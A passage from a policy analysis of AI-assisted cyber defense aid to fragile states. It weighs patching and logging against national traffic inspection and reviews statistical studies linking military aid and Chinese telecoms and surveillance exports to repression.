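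A general model is also easier to redirect than older software. A conventional detector needs a rule or a specially trained classifier for each kind of target, while a general model needs only a new instruction, such as "list staff who have contacted journalists" in place of "list accounts that behave as if someone has stolen them". A supplier can log and block such an instruction if it hosts the model, but it has no record of the instruction if the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Attackers can also exploit this flexibility, and CSIS describes attacks in which cleverly worded prompts turned a defensive system against its owner.

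AI could reduce intrusion by sorting the logs and passing on only the suspicious ones, so that fewer people read their colleagues' mail. But that depends on who writes the AI's instructions and who checks its results. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wants a person to review any AI-assisted action with material legal or privacy consequences, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that such human oversight can become meaningless when users don't follow the rules.

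### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

The safest use of AI in cyber defense is finding flaws so that someone can fix them, but the benefits have so far been slow to arrive. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. It counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the code (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*), a repair rate of about 4 percent.

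The true fix rate is probably higher. Anthropic counts 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports, or 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that Anthropic counts any flaw that a maintainer has released a fix for, while VulnCheck relied on the ledger's "fixed" label. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the harsh tone of its review.

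The backlog is growing even by Anthropic's count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in early September. By November the number of fixes had risen by 208, but the ledger showed about 2,800 more reports to maintainers.

One reason is that people have to check what the models find. By November 2 the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 percent of those they reviewed valid, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. But when VulnCheck wrote, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. Across the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5 percent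 of flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. So some of the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests.

Writing a good fix is hard too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws under varied conditions. Few of either model's patches fixed the flaw completely without changing the rest of the program. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The study began in May 2026 and used difficult cases, so newer models may do better, especially on routine flaws.

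A ministry that writes little software has no direct use for a model that finds flaws, but it does need to install other people's fixes. For example, Anthropic's list includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage patient and disease data. Ministries will also have more fixes to install, since one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual.

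Automatic updates suit a ministry with few engineers. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends them wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable, and notes that turning them on is often a simple change of settings. I think that is right for laptops and email. A payments server needs a test and a working backup first, because a bad update can stop it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. For work it can't do itself, the ministry could hire a security contractor, as OpenAI proposes for small hospitals and utilities, though it would then depend on the contractor.

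Log collection needs even more people. In August 2023, 20 of 23 US federal agencies missed a deadline for advanced logging, and agencies named lack of staff among their difficulties, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). If a donor gives a poor ministry a large logging platform but no analysts, the platform may do little for the ministry's defense and still give it a searchable archive of its employees' activity.

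### A finance ministry with two offers

Suppose a finance ministry in a country with 10 million internet users has 200 employees and three engineers. One supplier offers automatic patching, a second login step, offline backups, endpoint detection and a DNS filter, all limited to the ministry's own machines. Another offers deep packet inspection and DNS filtering at the national internet gateway, with a central log store at the telecoms regulator.

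| Attack | Package on the ministry's machines | Package at the national gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal uses a stolen password to make payments | The second login step blocks most attempts | Little help, because the login looks normal |
| Ransomware enters through an old server | Patching may prevent it, and backups allow recovery | May block known malware or its control server |
| Employee copies tax files to a USB stick | Endpoint records may reveal it | No help, because the files never cross the gateway |
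| Flood of traffic disables the tax website | Little help | Can filter traffic from abroad |

The first package protects better against three of the four attacks. The best argument for the gateway package is that it protects better against floods of traffic and gives some protection to hospitals and small firms that have no engineers. But the government could buy flood protection for the tax website alone and offer hospitals an optional DNS filter. The gateway equipment would also be a target. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks.

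The difference in exposure is much larger. The first package mainly collects data on the finance ministry's 200 employees, while the second collects data on up to 10 million people, or up to 50,000 for each employee. The regulator would hold the second package's records, so the ministry that was supposed to benefit wouldn't control them.

Suppose the regulator then uses a model to look for 1,000 opposition organizers in the gateway records, and the model classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It would find 990 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 other people. A court should reject such a list, but a security service might still use it to decide whom to question or watch more closely.

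The first package could also be misused. Finance ministry employees may discover that public money has been stolen, and endpoint records could help a corrupt minister find the one who told a reporter. The ministry could limit this risk by keeping the records only briefly and requiring a second official to approve searches about a named person. With those limits, I'd choose the first package even if the second were free.

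The table below ranks the functions for a ministry like this one. Ease of abuse means how little a government would have to change to use the tool on people outside the ministry. Both rankings are the author's judgment, and adjacent ranks could easily swap.

| Function | Defensive value (1 = highest) | Ease of abuse (1 = easiest) | Main reason for the abuse ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installing patches | 1 | 9 | Needs only a list of machines and software |
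| Backups and account security | 2 | 8 | Hold mostly the ministry's own data |
| Endpoint detection | 3 | 7 | Someone must install it on the target's device |
| Domain-name filtering | 4 | 3 | One new entry blocks a site, for the whole country if providers use the filter |
| Central log collection | 5 | 4 | Connecting telecoms records extends it to citizens |
| Phone and disk forensics | 6 | 1 | Works on any phone the police seize |
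| Traffic inspection | 7 | 2 | One new rule is enough at a national gateway |
| Flaw-finding | 8 | 6 | Takes skill to turn a flaw into a working attack |
| Decryption of traffic | 9 | 5 | Citizens' devices must accept a certificate |

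## Statistical studies of military and police aid

Researchers have tried to measure how often governments abuse outside help, which we can't infer from how easily they could abuse a tool. Their studies compare many countries over many years but cover only military and police aid. Most use American figures because few other donors publish systematic records.

### Repression after civil wars

Sullivan and colleagues theorize that aid makes repression easier and security forces stronger. They tested this on 171 civil conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012, following each country for up to ten years after the fighting stopped. Their human rights score combines several datasets on torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings by the state, and adjusts for monitors becoming stricter over time. Scores in these countries ranged from −2.85 to 1.58, with higher scores meaning fewer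 abuses.

Countries that had received military aid in the past two years scored 0.23 points lower than otherwise similar countries that hadn't. The gap was about a quarter of the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 0.95. Scores usually rose by 0.057 points a year after a war ended, so the gap equaled about four years of postwar recovery. A return to war was associated with a much larger drop of 0.59 points.

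The margin of error runs from about 0.08 to 0.39 points, and missing data cut the sample to 64 countries. The measure of aid is also crude. Software scanned about 14 million news articles for reports of one country giving another military aid, and the main analysis uses only whether a country had received any, so a shipment of trucks counts the same as a billion dollars. The authors argue that gaps in the news would hide an effect rather than create one, because reporters see more in open countries, which abuse people less. But foreign newspapers also cover countries in crisis more closely, and governments in crisis are more likely to crack down, which would make aid look more harmful than it is.

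A bigger problem is that donors don't choose recipients at random. When Sullivan and colleagues accounted only for each country's human rights record before the war, the gap was 0.47 points. Adding arms imports, renewed war, development aid and other differences reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.30, and unmeasured differences could reduce it further. An unmeasured factor as harmful as renewed war (0.59 points) would have to be about 40 percentage points more common among aided countries to account for a gap of 0.23 (0.23 / 0.59 = 0.39). No single factor seems likely to differ that much between aided and unaided countries, but several smaller ones together might explain the gap.

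Other versions of the test gave mixed support. Comparing each country only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences such as geography, shrank the effects of both military aid and arms imports but left them statistically significant. When the test instead measured how far scores moved between the first and sixth years after a war, military aid made no clear difference, but arms imports still did.

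### Whether the arms instrument is believable

Sullivan and colleagues tried to better isolate the effect of arms imports on repression. A government may import armored vehicles because it already plans a crackdown, so the imports may not be the cause of the repression that follows. One solution is to use an instrument, which is something that changes how many such weapons a country imports but has no other connection to repression.

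The study used imports of ships, satellites, air defenses and anti-submarine weapons to predict imports of aircraft, armored vehicles, artillery and missiles. Governments rarely buy equipment such as anti-submarine weapons for use against protesters, but those that buy the first group also tend to buy the second to keep their forces balanced. A tenfold rise in the predicted imports was associated with a score about 0.16 points lower, indicating more repression.

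Ships and air defenses strongly predict the other weapons, so the instrument meets the requirement that statistics can test. It must also have no other connection to repression, which is a matter of judgment, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The instrument comes from an earlier study, which says that governments also buy these weapons because of corruption, military greed and prestige. An army that can get warships it doesn't need can probably also defy judges and civilian ministers, which is one of the two ways that aid is supposed to cause repression. Governments also buy air defenses because of foreign threats, and a government that fears a foreign enemy may jail its critics as that enemy's agents.

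In a regression that included both groups of weapons, ships and air defenses had almost no link of their own to repression, which favors the instrument. But this is reassuring only if imports of armored vehicles don't reflect a plan to repress, which is what is in doubt. The estimates with and without the instrument are also close, so the instrument gives anyone who distrusted the ordinary comparison little reason to trust it more. The instrument has no bearing on the 0.23-point gap, because it was applied only to arms imports.

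### Development aid and limits on leaders

A tenfold increase in development aid, by contrast, was associated with a human rights score about 0.23 points higher. Sullivan and colleagues warn that this may be because donors avoid the most repressive governments. The same caution applies to their main finding, since military aid often goes to governments under threat.

If the contrast is real, it counts against the idea that aid does harm by making rulers less dependent on taxpayers, because development aid should have the same effect. Its better record suggests that the harm comes specifically from strengthening the security forces. Development aid isn't always harmless, though. Dreher, Pan and Schneider (2025), in *Foreign Aid and Targeted Political Violence*, argue that it gives local governments money to spend as they like, and that politicians use violence to win control of that money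 where institutions are weak.

Sullivan and colleagues found no sign that military aid does less damage where courts and legislatures can punish the leader, although the theory suggests it should. Countries with more limits on the leader had better human rights scores, but military aid was associated with the same drop in scores whether the limits were strong or weak. Strengthening courts may therefore still be worthwhile without making military aid any safer. The test is not strong, because it uses the formal limits in the first year after a war, and a leader can greatly weaken courts over the following nine years.

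Andrew Boutton argued in a 2019 article, *Of Terrorism and Revenue*, that foreign aid makes terrorism worse in personalist regimes, where power rests with one leader. Terrorism, though distinct from repression, gives such a leader a reason to repress.

### Splitting American aid by type

A yes-or-no measure of aid puts rifles and language lessons in the same category. *Building Partner Capacity* (Sullivan, Rincon Alvarez and Marx, 2024) therefore sorts more than $340 billion of American security assistance from 2000 to 2019 by what it paid for. The study counts combat training, weapons, equipment and other material support as lethal aid. Nonlethal aid includes noncombat courses, reform of defense institutions, humanitarian projects and work to stop the spread of dangerous weapons.

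They then compared the average amount of each kind of aid that a country had received over five years with its human rights record afterward. They accounted for its earlier record, income, population, recent conflicts and ties to the United States, among other things. They left out Afghanistan and Iraq, which received extraordinary amounts, but including them made little difference.

The coefficient on lethal aid was −0.051 for physical integrity rights, an index of freedom from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Aid is measured in natural logarithms, so a tenfold increase changes the index by −0.051 × 2.3, or about −0.12. The other results in the table use the same conversion.

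| Outcome | Scale | Change with ten times the lethal aid | Change with ten times the nonlethal aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical integrity rights | 0 to 8, higher is better | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Freedom of assembly and association | 0 to 2, higher is better | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Political terror | 1 to 5, higher is worse | +0.06 | 0.00 |

All three results for lethal aid are statistically significant, and none of those for nonlethal aid is. But the effects of lethal aid are small. A country whose lethal aid rose from $1 million to $10 million would lose slightly less than an eighth of a point on the 8-point index.

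The predicted drop in physical integrity scores is also oddly large at low amounts of lethal aid. *Building Partner Capacity* predicts that an otherwise typical country would score 4.9 with no lethal aid, 4.5 with about $27,500, and 3.8 with the largest amount, almost $9.4 billion. More than a third of the total drop therefore comes with the first $27,500, which might pay for a few officers' training. Part of the reason is that the regression uses logarithms, which treat the step from $1 to $27,500 as equal to the step from $27,500 to about $756 million. Countries that get any lethal aid probably also differ from those that get none in ways the regression misses. The paper says it can't make any claims about causality.

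The result for nonlethal aid doesn't prove it harmless either, because the margin of error includes harm a little over half as large as that of lethal aid.

For judging cyber aid, the article's biggest gap is the aid it excludes from its comparison. It leaves out law enforcement aid, which covers services and equipment for police, training in criminal investigation, and the monitoring of illicit finance, and would probably include a program for a police cybercrime unit. It also excludes counternarcotics, logistics, joint exercises, and aid whose purpose was unclear, which makes up about a quarter of the money. Where the information is available, the dataset records whether soldiers, police or civilians received each item, so researchers could use it to test whether the choice of agency matters. The article doesn't test this.

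### What happened to aid in Colombia

The most convincing causal evidence comes from a single country, Colombia, where American military aid goes to brigades that operate from particular bases. In *Bases, Bullets and Ballots*, Dube and Naidu (2014) compared 32 municipalities with long-standing bases to about 900 without any, from 1988 to 2005, to see whether violence rose faster near the bases than elsewhere when American aid increased.

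As aid increased, so did attacks by government forces and by the paramilitaries, illegal right-wing groups that often worked with the army against left-wing guerrillas. Each 1 percent increase in aid was associated with 1.5 percent more paramilitary attacks near bases, relative to the average municipality. By that estimate, doubling the aid would add about three attacks a year across the 32 municipalities. Guerrilla attacks didn't change.

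Washington might have sent more aid because violence near the bases was rising, so Dube and Naidu also used American military aid to countries outside Latin America as an instrument. This aid jumped after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for reasons unrelated to Colombia. With the instrument, the estimate for paramilitary attacks doubled to 3 percent, and the estimate for government attacks was 2.6 percent. This instrument is more believable than warships, because it's hard to see how aid to the Middle East would cause killings near a Colombian base except through a general rise in American military spending abroad. But it has only 18 yearly values, so anything else that changed around the bases after 2001 could look like an effect of aid. The rise in paramilitary attacks remained when Dube and Naidu allowed for separate trends near bases and for a shift after 2001, while the rise in government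 attacks was less consistent across their checks.

Dube and Naidu think the army was sharing its resources with the paramilitaries, partly because paramilitary attacks rose with aid even after they accounted for the government's own attacks. Human rights groups documented gifts of weapons, uniforms and transport. Military intelligence officers also handed over lists of suspected guerrilla sympathizers, some of whom the paramilitaries then threatened or killed. The lists are the more worrying precedent for cyber aid, because an agency can share a file of names and still keep it, unlike a brigade that gives away its rifles. A supplier of monitoring tools would need to know who else the recipient works with, which is much harder to check than who received the equipment.

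Counternarcotics aid drove the result. It was nearly six times as large as ordinary military aid, and it belongs to one of the categories that *Building Partner Capacity* excluded. Antidrug operations near the bases fell as aid rose, possibly because the army was using the aid against guerrillas. A grant's stated purpose may therefore be a poor guide to how the recipient uses it.

In election years, more aid was associated with more paramilitary killings near bases, especially where elections were competitive. Assassinations of politicians and community leaders fell as aid rose, but they fell less in election years.

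### Why killings may give a different answer

Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell (2017), in *Military Aid and Human Rights*, counted civilians killed by state forces, or with their involvement, in countries around the world between 1995 and 2012. Their results are easy to misreport because they used more than one measure of total aid. Higher total spending on training and engagement programs was associated with fewer deaths, the finding that *Building Partner Capacity* cites. But higher total military aid per person and a larger number of trainees were each associated with more deaths. For aid per person, a tenfold increase was associated with about 15 percent more deaths.

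Results also differed by program. Deaths were higher where the United States sold more arms or financed more arms purchases. They were lower where more officers attended American military schools through the International Military Education and Training program (IMET), and where the United States spent more on its international narcotics and law enforcement program. The law enforcement program supports foreign criminal justice systems and is probably the closest thing in the study to cyber aid for police, but it totaled only about $42 million over 18 years in these data.

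There are several reasons not to rely on any one of these results. For a counterterrorism fellowship program, more funding was associated with more deaths, but more trainees with fewer, which is hard to explain except as noise. More than 92 percent of the observations recorded no killings, so a few very violent conflicts can strongly influence the results. A further analysis, which considered only whether a country took part in each program and tried to account for how countries were chosen, found no likely effect for any measure except total military aid.

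Omelicheva and colleagues then replaced deaths with the physical integrity index, and aid was generally associated with worse scores. One explanation is that some training makes forces more disciplined, so they shoot fewer people but arrest and mistreat more. That would fit Englehart's finding that killings depend more on state weakness than political imprisonment does. The lower death counts could also be due to chance. The study's results can't show which explanation is right because the index combines killings with the other abuses.

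### Training and coups

Another dispute concerns whether training makes armies more likely to seize power. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Dillon Savage and Caverley, 2017) argues that training strengthens the military relative to the government. *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), their summary in War on the Rocks, reports that coup attempts occurred in 5.3 percent of cases where a country had received IMET training the year before, and in 2.7 percent where it hadn't. The odds were still roughly twice as high with training after they accounted for other differences. For an average country, the annual risk rises from 1 to 2 percent, according to Dillon Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states*.

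They think training gives officers status, contacts and a professional identity separate from their government. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had trained extensively in the United States and wore a Marine Corps pin afterward. Selection bias could lead them to understate the effect of training, because Washington normally cuts training for countries that have just had a coup, and those countries are the most likely to have another.

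*Building Partner Capacity* recounts that McLauchlin, Seymour and Martel challenged the claim that American training raises the risk of coups in 2022. They counted training under every American program and found a higher risk only with IMET, which accounts for 13 percent of trainees. This may narrow the original claim more than it refutes it, since a long stay at an American war college probably raises an officer's standing more than a short technical course does. But IMET is also meant for countries that can't afford to buy training, and poor countries tend to have more coups anyway.

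A cyber response team is unlikely to attempt a coup, so the coup figures don't apply to cyber aid, but the argument about status might. A course on installing updates shouldn't give a technician much political influence, whereas a prestigious fellowship for the head of an intelligence service could.

The effects of training also depend on what it teaches. In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Dillon Savage (2025) studied 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US Army trained Latin American soldiers. Courses in counterinsurgency, which taught soldiers to fight threats inside their own country, increased their influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare against foreign armies stabilized civilian control.

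### Where cyber defense falls

Cyber defense is nonlethal under the definition in *Building Partner Capacity*, because it isn't meant to help a state use deadly force and would be hard to use that way. But the dataset has no category for cyber aid, and its coding rules would often put the same help in different categories depending on who received it. The placements below are the author's reading of those rules.

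| Cyber aid | Likely category | Part of the comparison? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and network sensors for an army | Material support | Yes, as lethal aid |
| Forensic tools for a police cybercrime unit | Law enforcement | No |
| Course on cyber strategy for defense officials | Security sector education | Yes, as nonlethal aid |
| Patching for a finance ministry | Other nonlethal aid, or not security assistance at all | Perhaps, as nonlethal aid |

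An army's mail server would thus count as lethal, while the equipment that police use to copy journalists' phones would not count at all. Whether a tool is aimed at criminals and foreign hackers or at the population seems a better guide to the risk. Scharpf and Dillon Savage's results support this distinction, although they studied soldiers' political influence, not surveillance.

On that view, patching and account security for a civilian ministry most resemble nonlethal or development aid, which have the better records. Traffic inspection at a national gateway is more like counterinsurgency training, and phone forensics is more like police aid. The evidence on police aid is thin and contradictory. Omelicheva and colleagues found fewer deaths with a small law enforcement program, while Dube and Naidu found more paramilitary violence with a large antidrug program that went mainly through the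 army.

### How far the results carry over

Strengthening security forces in a fragile state tends to go with more abuse, and this general finding is the one most likely to apply to cyber aid. It appears in several datasets, and the postwar countries in *Arming the Peace* closely resemble the states that now need cyber defense. Donors therefore have a reason to give even harmless-looking help to a civilian agency rather than an interior ministry. The evidence for this choice is indirect because none of these studies compares the same aid given to both.

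The sizes of the effects carry over to cyber aid much less well. Most of these studies measure aid in dollars or trainees, but software is cheap to copy, and a system that monitors a whole country could cost less than equipping a few battalions. A small grant could therefore do more harm than these coefficients imply, while a large one might do none if it were spent on backups.

The outcome measures also don't cover much of the harm that cyber defense aid could cause. The physical integrity index would register the jailing of a journalist, but not a police officer reading her messages or a blocked website. The measure of assembly rights is more relevant. Relative to the length of its scale, it fell about as much with lethal aid as the physical integrity index did, so the harm doesn't seem to be confined to violence. But both measures may miss people who stay home from protests because they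 expect the police to identify them.

These studies also cannot show whether Chinese aid is better or worse than American aid. *Arming the Peace* includes news-reported aid from any government, but it combines all suppliers in one measure. The other studies cover only American aid.

A similar study of AI-enabled cyber aid could easily miss a real effect. *Arming the Peace* covered 64 countries, and its estimate had a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the estimate) of 0.078. A study with the same standard error would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22 points, which is nearly as large as the effect *Arming the Peace* found for military aid. If the real effect were about 0.11 points, the chance would be about 29 percent. The first studies of cyber aid will probably have fewer recipients and less precise estimates, so a finding of no effect on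 repression would be only weak evidence that the aid is safe.

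## Statistical studies of Chinese telecoms and surveillance exports

The studies of military aid can't separate Chinese suppliers from others and don't measure censorship or monitoring. Two newer studies address part of this. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), ask whether governments repress more online after receiving technology from Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), ask who buys facial recognition and similar tools, from whom, and when.

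### Huawei projects and online repression

Carter and Carter use records from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. The records list 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. About 90 percent of the money went to communications. The median transfer was $1.2 million, but Indonesia received $391 million, nearly a quarter of the total. Several fragile states, including Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Burundi, were also among the largest recipients.

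The measures of repression come from V-Dem, a project that asks experts on each country to rate how often its government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political posts on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for such a post. Higher scores mean more repression. On website filtering, the average autocracy scored 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28.

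Simply comparing recipients with other countries would be misleading, because Huawei's recipients tend to be poorer, more populous and more dependent on Chinese aid. Carter and Carter therefore use generalized synthetic control, a method that forecasts how each recipient's rating would have changed without Huawei. In outline, for autocracies:

1. Take the autocracies that never received a large enough transfer, and find the common patterns in how their ratings moved over the years.
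2. Use at least five years of the recipient's own history before the transfer to estimate how closely it followed each pattern.
3. Extend those patterns beyond the transfer to forecast the recipient's later ratings.
4. Subtract the forecast from the actual ratings, and average the differences over all recipients and years.

Suppose a recipient's filtering score rose from 0.5 to 1.1, and its forecast score without the transfer was 0.7. The estimated effect of the transfer is then 0.4. Carter and Carter also adjust for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity, and they analyze democracies separately.

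The table shows the results for transfers of at least $1 million. The last column uses difference-in-differences, a simpler method that compares changes in recipients with changes in other countries without building a forecast for each recipient.

| Form of repression | Autocracies | Democracies | Autocracies, simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.26 |
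| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 (not significant) | +0.28 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Arrests for online posts | +0.21 | −0.18 (not significant) | +0.13 |

Carter and Carter say the first three effects in autocracies equal 20 to 25 percent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and the effect on arrests equals about 10 percent. By their averages, the figure for filtering is closer to 18 percent (0.40 / 2.22). Larger transfers generally had larger effects; the estimate for filtering rises from 0.28 for transfers of at least $250,000 to 0.48 for those of at least $10 million. The effects also took a year or two to appear, about as long as a government might need to install the equipment. Both patterns make it more believable that the equipment itself matters.

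### Which of the effects hold up

The results for shutdowns and filtering are the most reliable. Both hold under the simpler method and stay about the same size when Carter and Carter require six to eight years of history before a transfer instead of five.

The result for monitoring, one of the main risks of cyber defense aid, is much weaker. It falls from 0.40 to about 0.17 when the method requires more years of history, and it nearly disappears under the simpler method. Carter and Carter consider the simpler method less suitable because it can compare new recipients with countries that already have Huawei equipment. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why only the monitoring result nearly disappears.

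Monitoring is also the hardest of the four for an outside expert to rate, because few people know whose posts the police are reading, whereas anyone in the country can check whether a website loads. Experts might simply assume that a government with close ties to China is watching its citizens. To test for this, Carter and Carter checked whether other kinds of Chinese support predicted the same ratings. The article reports no evidence that they did, but the figures in Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) contradict this. In autocracies, above-average Chinese official finance was associated with 0.31 more monitoring and 0.19 more arrests, both statistically significant. Development aid was associated with more shutdowns. Only filtering had no significant link to any of the other kinds of support.

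This doesn't prove that the experts guessed. Chinese state loans often pay for telecoms networks, so official finance might predict monitoring because some of it bought monitoring equipment. But the test can't rule out guessing either, although the article implies that it does.

Carter and Carter also repeated the analysis with ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores internet freedom. Autocracies that received at least $1 million lost about 3 points in total, mostly because obstacles to access and violations of users' rights increased. The score for limits on content, the category closest to filtering, did not change significantly. The sample is small, at just over 300 yearly observations, and the results for democracies range from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain depending on the minimum size of the transfer. I think the Freedom House results weakly support the general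 finding and don't support the result on filtering.

Another check is less reassuring than the appendix suggests. Carter and Carter hid some of the years before each transfer and tested whether the method could predict them. The errors were not statistically significant, but a small sample can pass this test just because its estimates are imprecise. An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a sizable error, which requires a low p-value. Theirs ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, so the data can't rule out a sizable error, yet the appendix describes the high values as desirable. The charts also show the number 9, which in this kind of chart is normally the number of recipients analyzed. If so, the estimates may depend on about nine countries.

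As with arms imports, the biggest threat to the conclusion is that a government may buy the equipment because it already plans a crackdown. The forecast won't account for that plan, so the method will count the crackdown as an effect of Huawei's equipment. Adjusting for protests and coups helps only if they prompted the plan.

Internet use grew almost everywhere in these years, which gave every government more to censor, and Carter and Carter did test whether this explained the repression. They found that growth in internet access, broadband and fixed telephone lines had no significant effect on repression, and they conclude that Huawei's transfers are distinctive. But they didn't test equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco, so their results can't show whether a European or American network would have had the same effect.

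### Democracies with weak courts

Carter and Carter report no clear or consistent effect in democracies, but filtering there rose by a statistically significant 0.14 at the lowest threshold, transfers of at least $250,000.

They also say the effects in democracies equal just 3 percent of the gap between democracies and autocracies. That is about right for filtering, but the estimate for monitoring in democracies is half the size of the one for autocracies, or 10 to 13 percent of the gap. The estimate for democracies isn't statistically significant, but neither is its difference from the estimate for autocracies (0.19, with a standard error of about 0.21). The claim that democracy protects people therefore has good support for filtering and shutdowns, where the differences are large, but little for monitoring.

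The results also depend on the cutoff for counting a country as a democracy. When Carter and Carter lowered it to include more partly democratic countries, the effect on monitoring in democracies rose to 0.39 and became statistically significant. Many fragile states with elections fall near that cutoff.

Other results in the appendix suggest that courts matter more than elections. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that Huawei transfers raise monitoring by about 0.54 in a democracy that scores 0.5 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 rule of law index, and lower it by 0.18 in one that scores 0.9. The effect reaches zero at a score of about 0.8. An active civil society and a free press were also associated with smaller effects, while fair elections made no clear difference to monitoring.

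In Sullivan and colleagues' study of postwar countries, by contrast, limits on the leader didn't reduce the harm associated with military aid. This may be partly because they measured formal limits once, just after a war, while Carter and Carter use yearly ratings and include how well the courts work in practice. Courts may also be better at restraining telecoms regulators than at restraining soldiers.

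Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei transfers, has effective limits on how its government uses personal data. In 2018, President Carlos Alvarado set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and Alvarado closed the unit. Carter and Carter don't say that the unit used Huawei equipment, so the case is evidence that prosecutors can stop data misuse in general, not misuse of Huawei technology in particular. Few fragile states have prosecutors who could do the same.

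### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja and colleagues study purchases, which brings them closer to measuring what AI adds. They started with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then used software to search company websites and news reports for more deals and had people check the results. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215, together only 28 percent of the total.

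The category is broad. It includes a Huawei safe city system in Laos, security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge in China, and Israeli technology that Brazil's police used against drug traffickers. Some of the buyers were private companies.

Mature democracies bought more, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Most of the mature democracies are richer and buy more of every kind of advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots, and adjusted for the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from the seller.

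China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to the same difference for its other advanced exports. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed almost no such difference. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy.

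Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Neither mature democracies' purchases from China nor autocracies' purchases from the United States showed this pattern. Chinese arms sales followed the same pattern, which suggests that governments were buying tools of control in general.

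The result for unrest is suggestive but fragile. The lowest of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the others barely are. The measure of unrest, produced by software that sorts news reports, includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The timing is also a little odd, because a large public contract can take more than a year to negotiate. Some governments may have been planning the purchase before the unrest began, and others may have announced it early to intimidate protesters.

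Beraja and colleagues also found that the quality of elections declined more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They suggest that both the purchases and the decline came from a government's decision to tighten control, and don't claim that the technology caused the decline. Of the 21 heavy buyers, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 light buyers, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance almost one time in five.

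### Whether sales favor autocracies

The two studies appear to disagree about China's customers. Beraja and colleagues find that Chinese sales of surveillance AI lean toward autocracies and weak democracies. Carter and Carter find that regime type doesn't predict Huawei transfers once they account for population, income, Chinese aid and several other factors. In Carter and Carter's raw totals, democracies received about 55 percent of the money, but without Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70 percent.

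The most likely explanation is that the products differ. Almost every government wants a cheap mobile network, and Huawei's equipment costs up to 30 percent less than its competitors'. Facial recognition is most valuable to a government that wants to identify people in a crowd, so a ruler who fears protests has more reason to buy it. If so, a supplier's full list of customers is weaker evidence of its contribution to repression than the list for each product. The same would apply to an AI company that sells both patching and traffic inspection.

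The studies also measure slightly different things. Carter and Carter measure how much money each country received, while Beraja and colleagues mostly measure whether a pair of countries made any deal, and compare that with trade in other products. Beraja and colleagues also group weak democracies with autocracies, and their data cover 2008 to 2021, while Carter and Carter's cover 2000 to 2017.

Steven Feldstein had concluded in the Carnegie report that regime type did not predict which governments used AI surveillance. Beraja and colleagues say their results hold even when they use only the deals from that report's sources, so the choice of comparison seems to matter at least as much as the choice of data. For example, a democracy and an autocracy may both have cameras, but the autocracy may have bought little other advanced technology.

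### Whether China exports its political model

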